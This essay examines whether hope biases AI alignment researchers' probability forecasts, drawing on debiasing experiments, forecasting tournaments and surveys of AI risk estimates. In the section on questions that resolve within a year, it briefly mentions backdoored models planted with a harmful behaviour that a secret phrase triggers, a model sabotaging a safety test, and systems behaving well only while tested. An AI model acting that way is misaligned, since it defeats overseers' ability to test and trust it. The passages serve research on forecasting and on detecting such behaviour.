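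In *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (Greenberg, 2021), Galef said she doubted that evolution had made people good at choosing when to deceive themselves. Self-deception might not matter much if people used it only where it helped them, an idea the economist Bryan Caplan calls rational irrationality. But Galef thinks people overrate the benefits because the comfort comes at once and the costs come later. A founder who tells herself that her company can't fail feels better today but may miss a flaw in her business plan. Galef also considers the research linking self-deception to happiness poor, so she doesn't use it to argue either way.

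### Feeling hopeful at low odds

Other writers let themselves feel hopeful without trying to change their goals or their calculations. In *Conviction without self deception*, Nate Soares thinks that people confuse feelings with beliefs because the two often occur together. A person who starts to feel excited about a project may stifle the feeling by reminding herself that such projects usually fail. Soares lets himself feel excited but doesn't treat the feeling as information about the odds. He warns that what works differs a lot from person to person.

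Hatfield-Dodds (2023), who works at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction between hope and factual claims. In *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that despair is of no use and described feeling "pretty optimistic". When a reader asked for a list of the facts left out because they were discouraging, Hatfield-Dodds denied having chosen the facts that way and said that hope is an attitude "to the facts, not a claim about the facts".

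In the same reply, Hatfield-Dodds found a 95% chance of human extinction within a lifetime credible, and considered a 10% chance of doom less credible than a 90% chance. Hatfield-Dodds also put the chance of having good enough tools for understanding AI systems when they are needed at between 0% and 40%. But finding a 95% chance credible is different from believing it, and the essay rejects high confidence in doom because the evidence is so thin.

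Hatfield-Dodds clearly tried to keep hope and forecast apart, and the grim figures make crude wishful thinking unlikely, but they don't prove that the attempt succeeded. Hope could lower someone's estimate from 97% to 95%, which would still sound grim. That is a shift of about 0.5 in log odds, not much smaller than the hopeful researcher's 0.65. Such a wide range of credible figures also makes any shift hard to detect. Much of the essay is about evidence, however. For instance, Hatfield-Dodds reported that efforts to make language models helpful and harmless had gone better than expected, which is a reason to raise the estimated chance of success as well as to feel better.

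In *Little Echo*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter about AI, describes feeling hopeful while keeping a pessimistic forecast. He was at a winter gathering in Berkeley whose theme was that humanity probably won't make it. He agrees with that forecast and says he acts on it. Yet he kept hearing in his head the slogan "I believe that we will win", from an advertisement for the US football team at the 2014 World Cup, which he points out the team didn't win.

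Mowshowitz may be using "believe" in a different sense from a forecaster's. Anna Salamon, in *Believing In* (2024), compares ordinary beliefs to bets on outcomes that the belief can't affect, and "believing in" something to backing a crowdfunding campaign, where a person's support makes success more likely. On this reading, Mowshowitz is supporting humanity without claiming that it will probably succeed. The card experiments showed a similar split between predictions and probability estimates.

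The two senses are easy to confuse, though. If a colleague asks whether a project will succeed, a researcher who believes in it may say yes without making clear which sense she means. A commenter on *Little Echo* agreed with Salamon but also quoted a stricter rule of Yudkowsky's, that beliefs are only for being true. Yudkowsky advises people who need something good to happen to make a plan for it.

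*i have hope*, a reply to Mowshowitz, avoids the ambiguity by dropping the word "believe". It uses "hope" to mean thinking that success is possible and worth working towards, not that it is likely. This is close to philosophers' standard account of hope, but adds a commitment to act.

Some people deliberately keep a hopeful picture in mind. *Feelings about the end of the world* mentions a woman who expects doom but stays calm and keeps working by thinking in terms of "we will win". This may do no harm if she switches back to her real forecast whenever she has to decide something, but she might stop switching back.

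Yudkowsky's *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025) gives the most detailed account of how to keep hope from changing a forecast. He keeps an "epistemic-instrumental firewall", meaning that he never lets the benefits of believing something influence whether he believes it. To get out of bed, for example, he pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture guide his body. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan and doesn't try to convince himself that he is more likely to get up than experience suggests. He also rejects "hyperstition", the fashionable practice of believing things to make them come true.

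Yudkowsky admits that hyperstition sometimes works for the people who try it. He thinks his own method gets the same result without a false belief, but he expects almost nobody to be able to copy it. He wrote it down mainly to encourage readers to find their own. So even if he describes his mind correctly, the method may be of little use to other people.

None of these introspective reports is strong evidence. If hope had raised a researcher's estimate from 30% to 45%, she would sincerely report that her estimate was honest and separate from her hope, just as she would if the evidence had led her to 45%. Many NFL fans also said they truly believed their predictions, which still favoured their own teams.

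### Working without hope

A person can also work on alignment without feeling hopeful, although expecting a plan to succeed, feeling good about it and putting effort into it usually go together. A researcher may give her plan less than a 10% chance, feel miserable, and still work hard because she thinks doing so is right or doesn't want to let her colleagues down. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* compares this to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the end instead of persuading themselves that a miracle will save them.

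The arithmetic supports her view, because a project that raises the chance of survival from 5% to 5.0001% does as much good as one that raises it from 51% to 51.0001%. Either adds one chance in a million, which for eight billion people saves 8,000 lives on average. She can therefore justify her work without thinking that success is likely or feeling any particular way about it. If she can keep going on that basis, she also has one less motive to inflate her estimate.

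Many people may not be able to work without hope. *Burnout depression and AI safety some concrete strategies* attributes most burnout in the field to a lack of hope rather than overwork, and says that humans did not evolve to be motivated by expected value. This is one person's impression, but most of the evidence that people can manage without hope is also personal impression. People who tried and couldn't may have left the field, leaving those the approach suited to describe it.

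The same writer recommends first estimating whether the work is likely to help, giving it up if the chance is too small, and only then looking for ways to stay motivated. That order is sensible because a researcher who writes down 30% before picturing success can later check whether her estimate has changed. But working without hope doesn't make the first estimate accurate, because pessimists can be biased too.

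An experimenter could test these methods fairly simply by randomly assigning several hundred people who work on AI safety to use Yudkowsky's framing, Ladish's or neither for three months. The experimenter would record how much work they did, what probability they gave alignment success, and their forecasts on narrower questions that would soon have answers. If everyone had access to the same news, a rise in one group's estimates would suggest that its framing had changed people's forecasts as well as their mood. Such a rise seems most likely in Ladish's group, because they would spend three months planning how to win, and a short planning exercise was enough to make Taylor and Gollwitzer's students more optimistic.

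## Which forecasting procedures reduce wishful thinking?

People can't reliably tell by introspection whether hope has changed their forecasts, so procedures that don't depend on self-control would help. Some procedures make forecasts more accurate, but few experiments have checked whether they do so by reducing wishful thinking.

Carelessness can reduce accuracy as much as hope does. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance for each of many events. A hopeful forecaster always says 45%. A careless forecaster with no wishes says 15% half the time and 45% the other half. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.2325, compared with 0.21 for someone who always says 30%. An improvement in Brier scores alone therefore doesn't show whether a study's participants became less hopeful or less careless.

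### Considering the opposite outcome

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They prompted people to consider the opposite in two experiments, one on how people read new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Such prompts have reduced bias in several experiments, but neither of these two asked people to forecast an outcome they wanted.

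Markman and Hirt (2002), in *Social Prediction and the "Allegiance Bias"*, tested a similar exercise on people with a favourite. They gave 150 students information about an upcoming college football game between Notre Dame and Miami. Some students supported one of the teams and others supported neither. Some of the 150 then imagined that a particular team had won and wrote down evidence that could explain the win. All 150 then rated the likely result from 1 (Miami will very probably win) to 13 (Notre Dame will very probably win).

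| | Explained a Notre Dame win | Explained nothing | Explained a Miami win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame fans | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Fans of neither team | 9.3 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Miami fans | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Explaining why one team would win made neutral students rate that outcome as more likely, but it had no reliable effect on fans' ratings. Fans wrote weaker explanations for a rival's win, and 10 of the 37 who had to explain one also argued, unasked, that their own team would win. An alignment researcher asked to explain how alignment could fail might likewise argue that it will succeed. Because explaining only one outcome can raise the estimates of people with no favorite, it would be safer to have people explain both success and failure.

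Another approach is to imagine the view of someone with the opposite preference. *To hope was to expect* (Rose and Aspiras, 2020) found that this weakened the link between preferences and expectations in the 2016 US presidential election. *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election* (Smith, Windschitl and Crawley, 2026) tested the exercise again with 329 people the day before that election, offering $1 for a correct prediction. It had no detectable effect on predictions or probability estimates. The results suggest that any reduction in bias was less than a third of what Rose and Aspiras reported.

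Knowing that rivals' wishes affect their forecasts evidently does not make people correct their own. In the 2020 study, some participants also had to guess what a supporter of the other candidate would predict. Of the Biden supporters in this group, 93.0% said a Trump supporter would predict a Trump win, so they seemed to know about the bias in others. Yet 86.1% of all the Biden supporters predicted a Biden win.

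Giving people better information may not help either. For a student thesis, *Attempts to Debias Wishful Thinking in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Norris showed some participants current polls, which favoured Clinton. Of the Trump supporters who saw the polls, 53.3% predicted a Trump win, compared with 37.1% of those who saw no extra information. The study had only 113 Trump supporters, so chance could explain the difference. Trump won, so the supporters who predicted his win were right, whether or not wishful thinking led them to that prediction.

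Markman and Hirt had more success when they told people they would have to defend their forecasts to someone whose views they did not know. They asked 44 fans of Indiana University's basketball team to predict a game against Michigan. One group expected their answers to stay confidential, and the other three expected to discuss them with an Indiana fan, a Michigan fan or someone whose allegiance they did not know. On a 13-point scale, where higher numbers favoured Indiana, the group expecting to talk to someone of unknown allegiance averaged 5.1, while the other groups averaged between 7.7 and 8.6. That group also considered more sides of the question in their written descriptions of the game.

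This is promising evidence about wishful thinking itself, but each group had only about 11 people. The study also had no neutral fans or bookmaker's estimate for comparison, so it can't show whether the fourth group overcorrected when they predicted that Indiana would lose by almost three points. They may also have given a cautious answer to avoid looking foolish in front of a stranger.

An alignment researcher usually knows what her colleagues and funders think about AI risk. To recreate the fourth group's situation, her organisation could tell her before she makes each forecast that she will have to explain it in a meeting with a reviewer whose views she does not know.

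### Estimating from comparable projects

Reference class forecasting starts from the record of similar past projects instead of the details of the current one. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006). The British government has required forecasters to use data from past projects when they estimate infrastructure costs.

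Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investment decisions in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* and found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few familiar cases. The gain can be large. LessWrong's *Outside view* describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline, on average, but finished one day before it. Predicting each student's date from the usual date for such essays would have given almost no average error. The clinical investigators would also have forecast their finishing dates far better by giving the usual rate.

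These results concern accuracy, but the method probably also limits wishful thinking, because a forecaster who starts from a record of past cases has less room to interpret details in her favour. She still has to choose the record, however. *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management* (strategy+business) notes that precedents are hard to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. People also disagree about what alignment resembles. It might belong with efforts to make earlier technologies safe, or with attempts to solve hard scientific problems by a deadline.

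Suppose an alignment researcher finds five plausible reference classes, with success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 45% and 60%. Their average is 33%. If she looks at the rates first, decides that the two most encouraging classes are the most relevant, and averages only those, she will get 52.5%. She could guard against this by choosing and weighting the classes before anyone looks up the rates. That would stop her from picking a class for its success rate, but all five classes could still be poor guides to alignment.

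The method is more useful for the parts of alignment that have a track record. A laboratory could list its last 20 safety projects, count how many met their original goals on time, and use that share as the starting estimate for the next one.

### Training, scores and teams

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report two years of results on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before 2012. They randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training and to working alone or in teams.

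The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Team members could share information and criticise one another's reasoning online. At the end of the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. This version of the score adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so forecasting 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

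| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Team, no training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Superforecaster teams | – | 0.19 |

Training and teamwork improved accuracy, and training also improved calibration. Superforecasters did far better than anyone else, but they were already the best forecasters. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their scores therefore don't show how much an average person would gain from joining such a team.

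The tournament doesn't show how much the scores helped, because all the forecasters could see their own. The football fans stayed biased despite weekly results, so feedback alone may not be enough.

Mellers and colleagues do not report what the forecasters wanted to happen, so we can't tell from the study whether training reduced wishful thinking. Correcting a forecaster who says 45% when the evidence supports 30% would improve this version of the score by 0.045, about as much as the training did. But better use of base rates could produce the same gain in forecasters who have no preferred outcome. Future tournaments could settle this with little extra effort by asking forecasters, before they forecast, which answer they want, and then checking whether training reduces the errors that favour that answer.

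The benefit of teamwork might not carry over to an alignment team forecasting its own work. Tournament teams predicted events they had no part in, and their members had learned to criticise one another constructively. When people discussed their own tasks as a group, their time predictions became less realistic.

Training can teach alignment researchers good forecasting habits, but nobody can score their forecasts of catastrophe in time for the scores to be useful. A catastrophe might leave no one alive to score them, and a year without a catastrophe is consistent with almost any estimate of the risk over the following decades.

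### Forecasters from outside the project

People's time estimates are less biased for other people's tasks than for their own, which supports using outsiders to forecast when a project will finish. An outsider's career doesn't depend on the project, and she hasn't spent months picturing how it will work.

Outsiders may also know too little to tell a promising project from a poor one. They might be less biased, but they may lack the kind of inside knowledge that the clinical investigators had about their treatments.

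A good general forecasting record does not guarantee accurate forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found in a 2025 paper that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks. The institute later surveyed experts about hard programming tasks. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of these tasks, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030.

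It would be sensible for the project team to supply the evidence and an outsider to choose the probability. The team might still forget or play down discouraging results, so the outsider should also ask for evidence from someone working on a rival method. This could reduce the effects of pride and ambition on a forecast about one project. It would help less with a forecast about alignment as a whole, because outsiders also want to survive and so hope that alignment succeeds.

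### Asking about hope and expectation separately

Surveys might reduce wishful thinking by asking alignment researchers how much they want an outcome before asking how likely they think it is. The first question would give them a separate place to express hope. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by comparing people who answer both questions with people who give only a probability.

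In the nearest test, Russo and Corbin asked baseball fans both which team they wanted to win and how likely each team was to win, and told them to ignore their preference when forecasting. Fans whom the researchers had not primed to seek consistency still gave their favourite teams probabilities about 15 percentage points higher than those from statistical models. The bias was 14.6 points when fans stated their preference first and 15.5 when they made the forecast first, which was not a reliable difference.

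Asking separate questions did not remove the bias, though the bias might have been larger without them. In the study of cancer patients, answering the confidence question first also did not lower patients' estimates for the trial as a whole. But a question about hope might work differently.

Asking people separately what they want and what they expect remains useful, because their expectations contain information that their preferences do not. In a set of 345 election races, 58.0% of respondents intended to vote for the eventual winner, while 68.5% expected that candidate to win. *Forecasting elections voter intentions versus expectations* notes that expectations still lean towards preferences. Recording both lets researchers measure how much.

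Nearly all alignment researchers want alignment to succeed, so the survey should ask about narrower topics where their hopes differ, such as which of two safety methods they want to succeed.

### Mental contrasting

In mental contrasting, a person imagines having achieved a goal and then thinks about what stands in the way. An alignment researcher might picture having a reliable test for deception in AI systems, then consider that she has no realistic examples of deception to try it on.

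The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expectations, which are judgments of how likely something is, from fantasies, which are thoughts and images of a desired future. Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, studied graduates looking for jobs, students with a crush on someone, students facing an exam and patients having hip replacements. In all four groups, those with positive expectations tended to try harder and do better over the following weeks or months, while those with more positive fantasies tended to do worse. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) suggest that fantasies let people enjoy success in advance, which weakens their effort when the goal is difficult.

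These findings are a reason to doubt that picturing a wonderful future will keep a researcher working, as Ladish says it does for him. But people with positive expectations may simply have had better prospects. The study also did not test whether fantasies distort probability estimates.

Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues (2005) found in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* that mental contrasting ties people's commitment to a goal more closely to their expectations of success. This finding concerns motivation, not calibration. If a researcher's estimate is already too high, mental contrasting could strengthen her commitment because of that error.

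This method could also discourage people who think success is unlikely, because it makes effort depend more on the odds. Most AI safety writers who recommend ways to sustain hope want people to keep working at low odds, so the method may not suit that aim. Thinking about obstacles might still improve a forecast, as considering the opposite is supposed to, but this would need its own test.

### A question that resolves within a year

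"Will alignment succeed?" is vague as well as remote, and vague questions are more open to wishful thinking. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people identified patterns, some of which could mean an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were worse at recognising the threatening patterns, especially when the evidence was ambiguous. Forecasters can reduce one kind of ambiguity by choosing a question with a clear answer.

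For example, suppose an independent group agrees to train 100 copies of a language model during 2027 and to plant in 50 of them a harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase. Other teams then try to identify the altered models among all 100. Forecasters could be asked, "By 31 December 2027, will any team correctly flag at least 40 of the 50 altered models while wrongly flagging no more than 5 of the others?" The question is void if the test does not take place. An optimist and a pessimist about AI could agree on whether this had happened.

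A researcher can learn almost nothing about her calibration from one such question, so she would need many. Suppose she answers 60 and also records which result she wants. She wants a "yes" to 30 of them, like the one above, and a "no" to the other 30, such as whether a new model will sabotage a safety test. The evidence supports 50% for each, but hope shifts her log odds by 0.65 towards the result she wants, so she gives about 66% to the first 30 events and 34% to the others.

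Her errors cancel out across all 60 questions, so a scorer has to compare the events she wants with those she dreads. She expects about ten more of the wanted events to happen than of the dreaded ones, but on average equal numbers will happen. Chance typically shifts that difference by about four, so 60 questions would probably be enough to reveal a bias of this size. It would take more questions if the results depended on one another, for instance because a single new model decided several of them.

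If she proved well calibrated on both groups of questions, people would have good reason to trust her probabilities for safety tests of current systems over the next year, and evidence that her wishes did not greatly affect those forecasts. They still would not know whether 30% is the right estimate for alignment success, which depends on systems that do not exist yet and that might behave well only while someone is testing them. Her wishes could also affect that estimate more, because she may care much more about humanity's survival than about a test result, and because she knows that someone will soon check her test forecasts.

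A "yes" to the question about planted behaviours would not show that alignment is likely to succeed, because behaviours that arise on their own may be harder to find than planted ones. Before the test, the researcher could write down how much each result should change her estimate. Suppose she thinks a "yes" has a 60% chance if alignment will succeed and a 50% chance if it will fail. A "yes" should then raise her estimate from 30% to about 34%, and a "no" should lower it to about 26%. If she raises it to 45% after a "yes", anyone who reads her notes can see that she has given the good news too much weight.

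## Do more hopeful AI researchers report lower risk?

No study published by December 2026 seems to have measured both hope and probability estimates in the same AI researchers, which would be necessary to answer this question. Existing surveys measure temperament, how much respondents like AI developments, or estimates of risk, but rarely relate one to another.

The closest study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, compared Americans' attitudes towards AI with their personality traits, social lives and mental health, and found that most of them disagreed with statements of doom. According to PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, the researchers used a ten-item personality test and wrote their own scale for views on doom. Because agreement with a statement isn't a probability estimate and personality traits don't measure hope, repeating the study with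 AI researchers would not show whether the more hopeful ones report lower risk.

A low estimate of risk isn't a reliable sign of hope either. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68.3% of the researchers thought that advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Those shares add up to 126%, so at least 26% of the researchers must have held both views. Hatfield-Dodds is an extreme example, since he felt hopeful while finding a 95% chance of extinction credible.

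### Optimistic leaders in a worried field

The best data on the temperament of alignment researchers come from a survey by AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The company recruited about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all through a post on the forum LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Participants filled in personality questionnaires and rated their agreement with statements about the field on a five-point scale. They also predicted how the alignment community would respond to the same statements.

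Most respondents did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Yet they were more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they predicted their colleagues would be. These answers are compatible, because a field can make significant progress and still not solve alignment in time.

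The wrong predictions matter to anyone who infers researchers' beliefs from their public statements. If a researcher thinks her colleagues are gloomier than she is, she may state a higher risk than she believes in order to fit in. AE Studio did not test whether this happens. The predictions may have been wrong only because participants were thinking of the field's best-known writers, some of whom are among its gloomiest.

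AE Studio measured trait optimism by asking people how well descriptions such as having a "glass-half-full" mentality fitted them. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a cluster of extremely optimistic people among those who lead alignment organisations. About 18% of the sample, or some 22 people, said they led or helped to lead one. AE Studio suggests that optimism motivates good leaders. Optimists might also be more willing to start an organisation, or years of encouraging staff might make people describe themselves as optimists.

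None of this shows that the leaders think alignment is more likely to succeed. A cheerful person can read the discouraging papers and conclude that the chance of success is 10%. The field as a whole also isn't especially cheerful. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions.

AE Studio reports no correlation between trait optimism and either p(doom) or the belief that alignment is on track. In its closest analysis, a machine-learning program predicted people's positions on alignment questions from their questionnaire scores and did better than chance. The most useful score for predicting support for a pause was how much a person valued liberty. Temperament and values therefore seem to have some connection with views on alignment, but AE Studio does not report how much optimism contributed. It describes the project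 as exploratory. It found a correlation of 0.19 between impatience for money and support for theoretical research, with a p-value of 0.03, but testing 20 unrelated pairs of answers would produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance.

AE Studio put the anonymised answers and its code in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone could calculate the correlation between trait optimism and thinking that alignment is on track, but nobody seems to have published the result. With about 125 people, a true correlation of 0.25 would have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, but a correlation of 0.1 would have only about a 20% chance. A tendency to tick "agree" could also create a correlation by itself, because it would make people look both more optimistic and more confident in the field.

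The sample may also be unrepresentative. One reader who had given up on the questionnaire because of its length argued that busy, senior researchers would do the same. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers in the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. These figures only partly address the complaint about seniority, and they do not show whether hopeful people were more likely to take part. Someone who had despaired of alignment and left the field would not have been eligible.

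### Do experts expect the developments they like?

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 developments on, among other things, how likely each was and how positive or negative it would be.

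Experts who rated the developments more positively on average also tended to rate them as more likely, with a correlation of 0.39 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.54). Among the public, the correlation was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Many of the 71 developments were harmful, so this may not be wishful thinking by experts, even though it looks like it. The table gives average ratings of likelihood and value for a few of them, on scales from −100 (will not happen, or negative) to +100 (will happen, or positive). The likelihood ratings are not probabilities.

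| Within ten years, AI… | Experts: likely | Experts: positive | Public: likely | Public: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | +60 | +50 | +69 | +4 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | −67 | +56 | −51 |
| divides society | +44 | −78 | +42 | −40 |
| has a sense of responsibility | −30 | +7 | −41 | −15 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −81 | −20 | −43 |

The experts clearly expected some things they disliked. If wishful thinking had influenced their expectations, those who most dreaded surveillance should have thought it least likely. The correlation can't show whether they did, because it compares how likely each person thought the developments were, on average, with how much they liked them, on average, and both averages mix pleasant and unpleasant developments. An enthusiast who thinks AI will be very powerful might expect both driverless cars and surveillance, and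 mind the surveillance less than her colleagues do. Both her averages would be high, even if her wishes had no effect on her expectations.

The random selection of developments could also produce a correlation. Suppose all experts rate every good development +40 on both scales and every bad one −40. An expert who happens to see ten good developments and five bad ones will average about +13 on each scale, while one who sees five good and ten bad will average about −13. Their averages would be perfectly correlated even though they want and expect the same things. This effect should be stronger among experts than among the public, because the experts' expectations varied more from one development to the next, so it could explain part of the contrast between the two groups.

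Experts' knowledge might explain some of the rest. A scientist whose diagnostic software works well in hospitals has good reason both to like medical AI and to expect more from it.

A better test would compare, for each development, how likely it seemed to the experts who liked it more and to those who liked it less. About 25 experts rated each development, which is too few for a reliable answer, but the 71 comparisons could be combined using the data Brauner and colleagues have published. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether liking a development made it seem more likely, because people might come to accept a development once they think it is inevitable.

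The same uncertainty affects a result from Field's survey of 111 AI experts. Field asked them when people should build AGI, and whether they agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Experts who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing (3.4 on a five-point scale), while those who wanted nobody to ever build it disagreed (1.8). Wanting AGI might make it look easier to control. But believing that AGI will be easy to control is also a sensible reason to want it soon, which could explain the result without any bias.

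### Gaps much larger than hope is known to produce

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2023), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debating, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

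The worried group's odds of catastrophe were about 208 times the sceptics', a gap of 5.3 in log odds. That is eight times the 0.65 that separates the hopeful alignment researcher from her colleague, and the one-dollar prizes in the card experiment shifted probabilities by only about 0.2. If hope had lowered the sceptics' log odds by 0.65, they would have said 0.23% without it instead of 0.12%, and the gap would hardly have narrowed. Hope could explain the gap only if the sceptics hoped much more strongly than the worried group, but presumably both groups wanted humanity to survive. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is larger than it would be between typical experts.

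The gap between the worried group and the sceptics depended largely on the question. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's economy or population tiny for at least a million years. They also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. For this wider set, the median was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics, a gap of only 0.4 in log odds.

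People who avoid unpleasant thoughts would probably not give disasters on that scale a 30% chance. The sceptics mainly expected everything to happen later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 in the worried group. Wishful thinking could conceivably lead people to predict that disaster will come only after everyone they love is dead, but the sceptics had another reason for their dates, that the world usually changes slowly.

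### What the question leaves open

The most recent expert forecasts, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), show how much an estimate can depend on assumptions about progress. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median probability that experts gave in May and June 2026 of AI directly causing such a catastrophe.

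| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For 2100, the risk estimates are 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, a difference of 1.7 in log odds. Two researchers could accept both estimates and still disagree about the overall risk. If these were the only possible scenarios, someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk at 3.6%, and someone who gave it an 80% chance would put it at 8.4%. The second person might well be more excited about AI.

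The experts on the panel associated rapid progress with larger benefits as well as greater danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. In another wave of the survey, reported in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The published summaries do not show whether those experts also gave catastrophe lower odds, because they do not compare each person's answers to the two questions.

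Wording and recruitment can affect survey estimates as much as assumptions about progress do. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed people who studied the long-term risks of AI. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer from 44 people was 30%. Another survey at about the same time asked 75 people, partly from the same organisations, for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was 10%, even though this question also covered deliberate misuse.

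That is a difference of 1.35 in log odds, in the opposite direction from what the definitions would suggest. The second survey listed possible answers from the lowest probability up, and 14 of them were below 10%, which may have made low answers seem normal. MIRI's staff, who tend to be pessimistic, also made up a larger share of Bensinger's sample. Anyone who compared hopeful people in one survey with less hopeful people in the other could mistake these differences for an effect of hope.

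AI researchers disagree widely even when they answer the same question. Kauk shows that 1,321 of them gave estimates from 0% to 100% on the widely used question about extinction or similar disempowerment. In a discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one commenter doubted that most machine-learning researchers have any state of mind that a probability of AI catastrophe would describe well. If so, hope may have influenced only the number such researchers wrote down, because they had no credence for it to influence.

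Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from human writing, including people's published estimates, so their agreement can't be used to detect a bias that human writers share, even if the models themselves have no stake in survival.

### Who joins, and who pays them

Bensinger's survey is also known for its differences between employers. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a median of 70%, while the median among those at OpenAI was 26%. MIRI had warned about misaligned AI for many years, and OpenAI was trying to build advanced AI, so each group gave the kind of answer that would suit its employer. (Its staff could also have had social motives for pessimism of the sort discussed earlier.)

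Selection would produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably end in disaster has good reason to join MIRI and to turn down a job at OpenAI. She might already have put the risk of disaster at 70% before she had any contact with either organisation.

Field's survey gives some evidence that company salaries don't fully explain scepticism about AI risk. Industry professionals were the most inclined to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 3.57 out of 5, but academics were close behind at 3.27. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, but the sample included only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme, so they may have been unusually alike.

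The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This is also evidence against working in industry having a large effect, although the forecasts were mostly about the speed of AI progress, and broad professional categories could hide differences between companies.

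*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned risk figures of about 10% to 25% while continuing to develop AI. The heads of AI companies have an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but this evidently doesn't reduce their public estimates to zero. They also have an interest in warning about it, because a warning can make a company look responsible and its products look powerful.

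The field's average opinion can also change when people leave. Suppose that half of 100 alignment researchers put the chance of success at 15% and the other half at 45%, for an average of 30%. Over a few years, 20 of the first group lose heart and leave, along with 5 of the second. A survey of the 75 who remain would find a higher average, 33%, and a larger share of hopeful researchers, although nobody has changed their estimate.

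### Shared evidence and stubborn disagreement

Researchers may also differ because they have seen different evidence. Field found a link between knowing about instrumental convergence and worrying about catastrophe, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

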